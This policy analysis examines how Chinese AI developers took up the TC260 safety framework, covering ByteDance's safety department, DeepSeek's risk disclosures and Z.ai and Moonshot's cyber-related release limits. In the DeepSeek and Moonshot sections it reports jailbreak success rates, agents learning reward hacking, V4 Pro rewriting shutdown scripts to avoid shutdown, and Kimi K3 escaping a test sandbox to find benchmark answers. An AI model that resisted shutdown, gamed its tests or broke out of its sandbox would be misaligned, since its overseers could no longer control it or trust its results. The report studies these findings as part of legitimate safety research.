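360 sells security software, so a government list of AI risks also describes its potential market. Some of the framework's entries translate easily into products, such as tools that scan plug-ins for malicious code, manage an agent's permissions or filter hidden instructions out of web pages. Version 3.0 also warns that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples may fail, which a vendor could cite when selling replacements.

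Other risks on the list have no matching product; for example, nobody sells a reliable remedy for a model that hides its abilities from its evaluators. A fair way to judge whether a security vendor uses the list only for marketing is therefore to check whether it also warns about the risks it can't fix. Security companies responded quickly to the OpenClaw scare. After the government agencies issued their warnings, leading Chinese cybersecurity companies published guidance on deploying the agent safely, according to AI Safety in China. The guidance was probably useful to customers, and it also introduced them to companies that sell protection.

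Cloud providers have the same incentive. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Alibaba Cloud held a forum on infrastructure for agents. 赵 reports in *阿里云WAIC论坛：“AI爆发不靠一两颗芯片* that the company presented sandboxes and security alongside computing power, databases and teamwork tools. 赵 treats security governance as an area where AI clouds now compete. In this setting, agent risk is an ordinary business problem, and customers can rent sandboxes to address it.

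The AI Industry Alliance has encouraged this by working on agent safety mainly through cloud providers, collecting their best practices and testing their platforms.

Tencent had its own vocabulary before the framework. Gu, Liu and colleagues list it with Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and SenseTime among the companies that had published AI principles by 2024, and say that such principles generally include being "safe and controllable". A Tencent document that uses that phrase today could be repeating the company's own principles.

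The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is much more explicit. Its experts and contributors include staff from 360, Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Ant and Huawei, but not ByteDance. The report's glossary has an entry on "catastrophic and existential risks", which mainly involve loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

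The report's risk categories are not TC260's. It has five areas:

- misuse and crime
- the integrity of information
- critical systems
- effects on society and how people think
- catastrophic and existential risks

The writing group considers the first three the most pressing and says nobody yet understands well enough what could trigger the last. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The alliance's safety commitments, which all six of these companies had signed, contain no such thresholds.

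The contributor list shows that by late 2026 each of the six companies had somebody working with specialists on catastrophic risk, so ignorance of the subject can no longer explain its absence from a company's own documents. The list does not show that the companies now accept thresholds. It includes people who only provided comments, and the writing group came from universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference's own staff. According to an explanatory note, the findings do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

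### ByteDance's safety department, October 2026

ByteDance made the clearest organisational change of the seven. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for safety and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门*, relays an internal email obtained by the state-backed newspaper The Paper. Yan Lin runs the department, which has the English name "Seed Model-Alignment&Preparedness", and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. It takes in Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some people from the chat team.

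According to The Paper, this is the first separate safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier lab. Most other labs had left the work to their companies' general compliance systems. A compliance team usually checks whether a product meets the rules, and much of China's binding regulation concerns content. A team inside the lab can work on how the model is trained.

Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026) quotes ByteDance's reasons for setting up a separate model safety department, which include making its agent models safer and guarding against risks from frontier capabilities such as CBRN. CBRN is the list of weapons used abroad, not TC260's list, and "Preparedness" is also a term from OpenAI's safety policy. Seed used its foreign competitors' terms for weapons risk even though ByteDance's cloud business had helped TC260 draft a guide on the safe use of AI earlier in the year.

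The email is less definite about loss of control. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) translates one aim as reducing "misuse and unintended model behavior" as models become more capable and autonomous. 杨's article gives the Chinese for the latter as 行为偏离 (deviating behaviour). This is close in meaning to the entry TC260 had added a month earlier on models whose behaviour departs from expectations. But the phrase is such a natural description of misalignment that the similarity is weak evidence that ByteDance took it from TC260. 杨 adds that cyberattacks by escaped agents had become frequent, but presents this as background to the decision, not as ByteDance's own explanation.

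On 14 October Seed announced publicly that it would hire ten researchers for the department, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) sets out three lines of work:

- rules for how models should behave, with a system of safety evaluations
- better safety training at every stage, including automated contests in which models attack and defend against each other
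- protection against "unknown risks", with ways to monitor them, block them and trace their causes

凤凰网's summary of the public post mentions neither the weapons that ByteDance named to Caixin nor 失控 (loss of control). "Unknown risks" could include a model that evades control, but it could equally mean a new kind of jailbreak. The wording may be vaguer only because the post is a recruitment notice.

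AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Seed promised the safety team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and said it would seek independent testing. Reuters called the announcement a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. If Seed keeps the promise on computing, that will matter more than the team's title, because safety training and automated testing on large models take a lot of computing.

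Seed gives a commercial justification for the department, describing safety and alignment as a core capability that decides whether a model can be deployed at scale. That may be a stronger motive than goodwill, since customers who give an agent real permissions want it to stay within them. But it supports work on reliable agents more than work on weapons knowledge, which few customers would notice. The department's reported remit includes evaluations and monitoring, but no threshold at which Seed would hold a model back. Part of the department was formed by reorganising people who already did related work.

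ByteDance has a second new unit with "safety" in its name. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) reported in August that the company had created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Seed. The Chinese word for "safety", 安全, may mean little more than data security when a title pairs it with data, so this department should not count as evidence of concern about frontier risks.

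### Different words for different audiences

The clearest pattern in these texts is that the audience predicts the wording better than the date does.

| Text | Main audience | Severe risks named | Uptake of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu, Liu and colleagues, mid-2024 | Governments and scholars | Loss of control; misuse by terrorists | None possible, as it came first |
| Wu's Apsara speech, September 2025 | Developers and investors | None | None |
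| Fu's interview, July 2026 | Journalists at a policy event | A model acting outside its sandbox | General overlap |
| Alibaba Cloud's forum, July 2026 | Customers | Agent security, as a service | General overlap |
| ByteDance's email, October 2026 | Staff | CBRN; misuse; deviant behaviour | General overlap |

Alibaba's statements hardly moved closer to TC260's over time, as they should have if the framework had changed how the company thinks about AI. Alibaba's employees discuss loss of control most directly in the earliest text. Wu's 2025 speech, the only one of its kind available in full, does not mention the subject, although TC260 had made it a principle a few days earlier.

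The writers' jobs explain part of this difference. Gu, Liu and Fu work on policy and write partly for officials. Wu has to persuade developers to build on Qwen and shareholders to pay for data centres. As a result, investors heard about self-improving AI from Alibaba's leadership without the warning that Chinese regulators attach to it. Executives everywhere leave risks out of product launches, so the omission does not mean that Alibaba tests its models carelessly.

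ByteDance's email was for staff, so it doesn't fit a simple split between regulators and the market. It names weapons risks more precisely than Alibaba's draft for governments does. Safety researchers are a fourth audience, whom Chinese labs have only recently begun to court in public. Many of these researchers read OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, so a lab that wants to hire them in San Jose has good reason to write "CBRN" and "preparedness" instead of quoting TC260.

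## DeepSeek's risk disclosures

DeepSeek has published far more about how its models behave in tests than about what it would do if one turned out to be dangerous. The company, based in Hangzhou, became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Its early disclosures covered harmful content. By late 2026 they also covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, mostly in terms that researchers abroad use.

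### The safety report on R1

Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the same month the CAC released version 2.0 of the framework. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, warns in its ethics statement that attackers could trick the model into giving dangerous answers, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning would make those plans more workable. It also warns that people could retrain a public model in ways that damage its protections. TC260 first stated the retraining problem this plainly in version 3.0, a year later.

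The tests in the accompanying safety report mostly covered other topics. DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The subjects fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harm to people, and moral and ethical issues. They include gambling, cults, threats to national security, academic honesty and fidelity in marriage. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers in more than 95 percent of the sampled cases. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, drawn from a collection of 2,232.

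| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which compares them with written standards. The system can then withdraw the answer. The filter works partly by refusing often, and with it on, R1 refused 87.3 percent of the jailbreak questions.

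Guo and colleagues sum up R1's built-in safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for ordinary questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. The safety report also praises R1's handling of questions about illegal behaviour, but this holds only with the filter on. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent of those questions, the worst result of any model in the comparison. People who download R1 get the model without the filter. DeepSeek advises developers to build a similar one, which helps a company running a chatbot but doesn't stop someone who runs the model themselves to get the explosives plan.

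The categories are closest to Chinese content rules. The filter's eleven standards require answers to respect local policies and "public order and good morals", and they forbid help with getting around network restrictions. One standard covers weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, along with gambling and drugs. Neither the standards nor the 28 subjects include an AI system that escapes human control. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found in November 2025 that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. DeepSeek's own question set fits the Chinese pattern, but its researchers also ran six public benchmarks, most of them foreign. R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 on these benchmarks with the filter and 85.9 without it.

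DeepSeek ran at least some of these tests after it released R1. The comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1, and the researchers collected some benchmark scores in April 2025. The published results therefore don't show what DeepSeek knew when it decided to release the model.

### What DeepSeek tells its users

*Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an undated document on the company's website, explains DeepSeek's models to the public and divides their risks by cause. The first cause is immature technology, with hallucination as the only example. The second is misuse, under which DeepSeek lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination.

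This looks a little like version 1.0's division into inherent and application risks, but Alibaba's researchers had described a similar division before the framework existed, so the overlap is only general. DeepSeek also states that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks arise from its application. A company following TC260 would hardly have written that, since the framework's first class consists of risks in the technology itself. For example, TC260 lists bias among the defects of models and algorithms, and a model can discriminate without anyone misusing it.

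The contents of DeepSeek's document are much closer to the 31 risks in the national standard on generative AI services than to the Framework's risk terms. The document does not mention weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. DeepSeek says it assesses and red-teams its models and has an internal system for managing risk, much as it promised when it signed the industry alliance's commitments in 2024. It was absent from the 2025 round. DeepSeek gives no test results and no threshold for holding a model back.

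### An evaluation that stayed private

DeepSeek may have tested for frontier risks by the autumn of 2025 without publishing anything. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed a "frontier risk evaluation". The report did not establish the evaluation's scope or date, and DeepSeek did not comment.

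Even the subject of DeepSeek's evaluation is uncertain, because Chang and Hsiao also describe the evaluation as an assessment of risks to public safety and social stability. A frontier evaluation would normally look for help with weapons, hacking or self-replication, whereas a study of social stability could be much closer to the content checks that Chinese regulators already require. Their article discusses version 2.0 of the framework but reports no connection between it and DeepSeek's evaluation. Because the evaluation is unpublished and its content is unknown, it can't be counted as an application of TC260's categories.

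### Agents that cheat in training

DeepSeek's most original work on risk began with an engineering problem. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, training reinforces that too. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might edit the test that its code keeps failing.

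In 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek listed reward hacking among the limits of their method. Fixed rules can check answers in mathematics and code, but judging an essay takes another model, which the model in training can learn to fool. This risk grows with longer training. For tasks like essay writing, DeepSeek relied on examples written by people and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

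Outside researchers later measured reward hacking in DeepSeek's models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares V3 with R1-Zero, a research version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The two models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but OpenAI's and Google's models showed a gap in the same direction. DeepSeek's were the only pair whose weights and training records the researchers could verify. Because DeepSeek publishes nearly everything, outsiders got safety evidence that a policy document wouldn't have given them.

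In September 2026, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* reported on a paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to the paper, agents already learn to exploit loopholes in the system and bypass the intended way of solving a problem. Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing this behaviour in its newsletter the following month.

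TC260 had described much the same conduct in version 3.0 on 14 September. The paper came out within about two weeks, too soon for DeepSeek to have done the work in response, and the company had been using the term since 2025. If there was any influence, it was more likely that of developers on TC260, which took its examples from industry reports. DeepSeek uses the terms common in machine learning research worldwide here, so the paper overlaps with the framework in substance but not in wording.

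### The test that DeepSeek paid for

In 2026 DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version of V4 Pro, its flagship open-weight model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out in late November. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests for a fee fixed in advance, and DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

The assessment covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the severe risks in the European Union's code of practice, except that the weapons category is limited to biology and chemistry. "Systemic risk" is also the EU's term. TC260's list also includes nuclear weapons and missiles. But Concordia AI chose the categories, so they are stronger evidence of what DeepSeek was willing to pay for than of how the company itself thinks about risk.

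Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the strongest models in all five areas. The model can help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may make laboratory troubleshooting easier for people who lack the knowledge.

In the tests for loss of control, the model showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. TC260 had described this behaviour two months earlier in version 3.0. The percentages call for some caution because the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests. It also tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment,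 which DeepSeek's own researchers were trying to train agents not to do.

Like R1, V4 Pro was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its defences, and guardrails raised them by 18 to 47 points. The August version was much safer than the April one, but people who download the weights can still leave the guardrails off. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through its online interface, so the results don't show how the model behaves after someone retrains it.

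The report appeared about three months after the model version it covers, too late to affect that release. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek announced plans to write criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). The headline overstates the plan, which sets no limits yet. The plan is still a real change, because DeepSeek's document for users commits it to releasing all its model weights under a permissive licence. If the criteria are based on weapons or loss of control, they will be DeepSeek's first published rule for acting on the framework's extreme risks, whether or not it took the terms from TC260.

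### Jobs, rivals and control

Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher and listed contributor to the R1 paper, spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Reuters reported that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He thought people could start losing their jobs to AI within five to ten years, and that AI could take over most of the remaining work in the decade after that.

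Chen's pessimistic remarks overlap with the entry on work in version 2.0 of the framework, but they are no evidence that DeepSeek worried about loss of control. Although version 2.0 classes both weaker demand for labour and uncontrollable AI as derivative risks, machines that did exactly what employers asked would be enough to bring about Chen's scenario.

Another DeepSeek employee spoke up in September 2026, in the week TC260 released version 3.0. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, reports an engineer's warning that American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could end up controlling the most advanced AI. The engineer's solution would presumably be more open models, which the framework treats as both a benefit and a source of risk.

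The remark closest to TC260's concerns is the warning about extreme misuse in the 2025 *Science* article that Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote. R1's contributors include a Shaoqing Wu, very probably the same person. If so, at least one member of R1's team had publicly discussed such risks, though the safety report on R1 barely covered them.

### Why there are more tests than policies

Compliance explains the early disclosures well. The filter's standards refer to local laws and policies, and the document for users is framed around their right to know. But the Chinese rules on generative AI that shaped those texts don't call for tests of whether a model resists shutdown. European rules may have been a motive for the Concordia AI assessment, judging by its categories, but DeepSeek did not answer the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

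DeepSeek's risk disclosures probably take their form from the customs of scientific publishing. The company states that it publishes a technical report for each model, and its fullest safety results came with a journal paper. Tests run after the model's release suggest that the journal's review may have prompted those results. Papers have to report results and limitations, but they aren't expected to say when a developer would withhold a model.

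A shortage of staff is harder to establish. The R1 paper lists just under 200 contributors. It describes the core authors' work on algorithms, data, evaluation and infrastructure but credits none of them with work on safety. It does not give the other contributors' roles, so some of them may have worked on it. Writing a short policy would take few people, although running the tests behind it would take more.

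Chang and Hsiao quote Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, who thinks Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because they would have trouble winning over regulators and investors with a model that looks risky. She says American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money. DeepSeek's silence about its 2025 evaluation is documented, but the motive is Sun's interpretation. Her explanation fits 2025 better than late 2026, when the company gave up any veto over a report that found its flagship model rewriting shutdown scripts.

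## Release limits at Z.ai and Moonshot AI

Z.ai and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their best models, and in 2026 both limited a release because the model was good at breaking into software. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in the autumn. TC260's framework has listed AI-assisted cyberattack as a risk since version 1.0 and the criminal use of open models since 2.0, so it had a fair chance of influencing both decisions.

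### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls before publishing the weights. But Z.ai sold access from the start through subscriptions and its API, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Selected security partners got a separate tier of access in controlled environments, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai reserved the more sensitive exploit features for them.

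Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. In post-training, a developer has an existing base model attempt tasks and reinforces what succeeds. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June, so the whole gain in cyber capability came from post-training.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best US score in Z.ai's table |
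|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities, over 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Anthropic's Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Progress in attacking hardened software, over 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym | Exploit tasks solved, out of 869, on a six-hour budget | 39 | 130 | 293 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) |

"Faster than we expected" describes GLM-5.3's progress in exploiting vulnerabilities, which means turning them into working attacks, better than its progress in finding them. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company can't have been surprised that it got better at this. The jump came in exploitation, where scores more than doubled. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai rewarded the model for discovering flaws, and the model went on to pursue whatever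 rewards it could get for exploiting them. If that is right, training the model in a skill that defenders want also improved its attacking skill more than Z.ai had planned.

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so the 54.4 percent doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 broke into half its targets. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in Z.ai's table. But when American and British government testers ran K3 on the same 41 tasks in July, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it an average of 20 times.

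Z.ai disclosed little about what the two-week review tested. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) lists Z.ai's outside red-teaming partners, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An-Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. But Z.ai had these results by launch day, and they measure what the model can do to other people's software, while the review was meant to test the controls on the model itself. The model card reports no results from the review, such as how often GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests or how much retraining it takes to undo the refusals.

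Z.ai added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model as it works and training to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets only the protection from training, which further training can remove.

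Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, while it was still holding back the larger GLM-5.3. People had already been testing Flash under the anonymous name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Flash has 321 billion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. The cyber table in the GLM-5.3 model card doesn't include Flash, so the card doesn't show how much of the larger model's worrying cyber skill Flash shares. By 2 September users had downloaded Flash more than four times as often as GLM-5.3.

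The full weights were due on 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, gives their release date as 25 August. That is hard to reconcile with DeepLearning.AI's article, which covers the Flash release and still describes the larger weights as forthcoming. The earlier date may be when Z.ai created the download page, but either way Z.ai kept to its timetable.

The licence for the larger model unusually requires some companies to pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. The requirement applies to companies that sell access to hosted models and have, with their affiliates, more than 10 billion dollars in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause is poorly targeted as a precaution against hackers, because large cloud companies can afford to screen their users, while small hosts and individuals face no review. A better explanation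 may be that it gives Z.ai power over the competitors best able to resell its model.

### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 post-trained with far more computing power, and promises the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November.

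Moonshot had run into the same pattern as Z.ai. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, although someone had included those tasks in its training.

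Moonshot removed the security data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run arbitrary code with the software's protections on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the other models.

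| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

Without the removal of material labelled "security", K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, roughly a sixth. A model that learns to program very well apparently learns most of what it needs to write exploits even without that material. The released model fails about twice as often as the unfiltered one, which might slow an attacker down, but it still solves four tasks in five.

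The cut looks more significant beside Moonshot's stated aim, which was narrower than making the model harmless. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that, when introducing the model, the company said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cut also took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it.

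This is a release rule, which few Chinese developers have published, but Moonshot's limit is relative. It rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic puts a stronger model on sale, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines stay fixed when competitors improve. If closed models could one day take down a power grid unaided, the rule would let Moonshot publish weights almost as dangerous a few months later.

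Removing data from training holds up better against jailbreaks than training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't easily bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. This matters for Kimi because its refusals were weak. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart found in July that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Someone with security data can still restore the knowledge Moonshot left out by retraining the model, although this is expensive with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

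The limits cover only one risk. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. TC260 added similar behaviour to its list a month later. Removing cyber data addresses this behaviour at best indirectly, by making the model somewhat worse at breaking out.

### The reasons they gave

Z.ai told the public that the model's dangers justified a delay, but that it was useful enough to release. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X, adding that the world also needs "an open shield". On the same day it announced a programme that lets maintainers of open-source projects use a GLM model to scan their code for bugs. At least one incident supports Z.ai's argument. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate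 because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests for help. Z.ai also conceded that it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were out.

Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review, and that capability should spread gradually.

Neither company is known to have cited the framework in explaining its decision. Z.ai could not have cited version 3.0, which came out a month after GLM-5.3, but version 2.0 had been out for eleven months. Version 3.0 had been available to Moonshot for more than five weeks. None of TC260's distinctive phrases appears in either company's explanation, and the tests in Z.ai's table are international benchmarks.

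The regulator's warnings about biology and loss of control, which Concordia AI reported on 10 September, are also missing. Z.ai was delaying because of cyberattacks, which those warnings did not concern.

Both companies use foreign laboratories as a benchmark. Moonshot judges what it may release by comparison with closed models, and Z.ai's table lists its scores beside Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Neither company describes its limits as copied from those laboratories. Neither gave a commercial reason for holding back, though warning that a model hacks almost as well as the leading American ones also promotes it. A third party's copy on Hugging Face of the application form for Z.ai's partner scheme, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, uses sales language, inviting organisations to explore "potential collaboration opportunities".

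### Did the framework have a hand in it?

Z.ai and Moonshot may have taken up the framework's ideas without using its terms. Both measured an ability that TC260 lists as a risk, found too much of it and changed a release. Moonshot's method resembles the framework's remedy for weapons misuse, which is to keep sensitive data out of training, but Moonshot applied it to hacking. Z.ai had promised careful release when it signed the Seoul commitments and those of the industry alliance. Not mentioning TC260 at launch is weak evidence against this, because the launches were aimed at developers around the world, few of whom have heard of the committee.

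Recent events in the United States better explain Z.ai's decision. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the US government had temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's guardrails and exposed the cyber abilities of the underlying Mythos model. The government had also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected trusted partners. Weeks later, Z.ai gave its most sensitive features to selected security partners. Its restriction on the weights ended after a fortnight, while Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

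Beijing was also pressing Z.ai through the Ministry of Commerce, which has no part in the framework. That summer the ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the options went as far as barring public release. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were already warning that a regulatory shift might be imminent. A company facing a possible ban had good reason to show that it could manage the risk itself, and a two-week delay was an easy way to do so, though no source connects the delay to the consultation.

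The heavier pressure on Moonshot came from Washington. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. Lawfare reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and that the Treasury secretary warned that sanctions were "on the table". A company in that position gains from looking responsible abroad. China's draft export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, came out only about a week before K3.1 Pro. Moonshot must have settled the training data well before then, but it could have known that rules were coming.

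On balance, the limits mostly had causes other than the framework. Both companies limited the one ability that had jumped in their own tests and that foreign governments were complaining about. If they had been working from TC260's list, there would probably be some sign that they had considered the other extreme risks, such as a weapons test or a response to K3's escape from its sandbox. Both decisions therefore count as general overlap with the framework. An internal procedure that used its categories would show that the companies applied it, but nobody has published one. The decisions are much stronger evidence of caution than a citation of the framework would be. A Concordia AI researcher believed that Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying the release of weights on safety grounds.

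### What a delay of the weights can achieve

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to a new jailbreak by blocking it, closing the accounts involved and checking its logs for earlier misuse. It can do none of this for copies of the model once it has published the weights, so withholding weights postpones a step it can't take back. Limits on hosting also have little effect after publication, because other companies can offer the same model. Scientific American makes this point about Kimi K3 and notes that Moonshot can still sell its own access. A short delay in publishing the weights costs a developer little because it is the only seller until then.

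In two weeks, partners can attack the model and report which attacks succeed, and the developer can train in more refusals before the weights are final. Defenders can also use the model to scan their most important systems before attackers have an unrestricted copy. The British government's AI Security Institute, quoted in Import AI (2026), had written that defenders have a "short window" before the cyber abilities of the best closed models reach people without the safeguards. Z.ai's delay made that window slightly longer.

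The two weeks from 14 to 28 August can't have been long enough to fix the flaws GLM-5.3 had found. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and Z.ai's partners had more than 2,400 to report. The wait also didn't make the model any worse at writing exploits, unless Z.ai retrained it in between, and the scores on its model card are the ones from the launch. By 2 September, one set of compressed versions, which run on cheaper hardware, had over 74,000 downloads.

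The length of Z.ai's delay also looks less remarkable beside ordinary practice. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after the hosted version, without presenting the gap as a safety measure, and waited about as long with K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's delay was perhaps three days longer. Its stated reason and the work with outside testers were new. A delay of this kind would be a much stronger safeguard if the developer said beforehand which results would prolong it. Z.ai announced the end date together with the delay and doesn't appear to have named any finding that would have changed it.

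## What outside assessments found about safety practice

The highest overall grade for a Chinese company in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index was a D-. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index and bases it mostly on what companies disclose. Other assessors have tested Chinese models, counted safety disclosures or talked to people close to the laboratories. None of them set out to measure whether companies follow TC260's framework, so their results are only indirect evidence of uptake.

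### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

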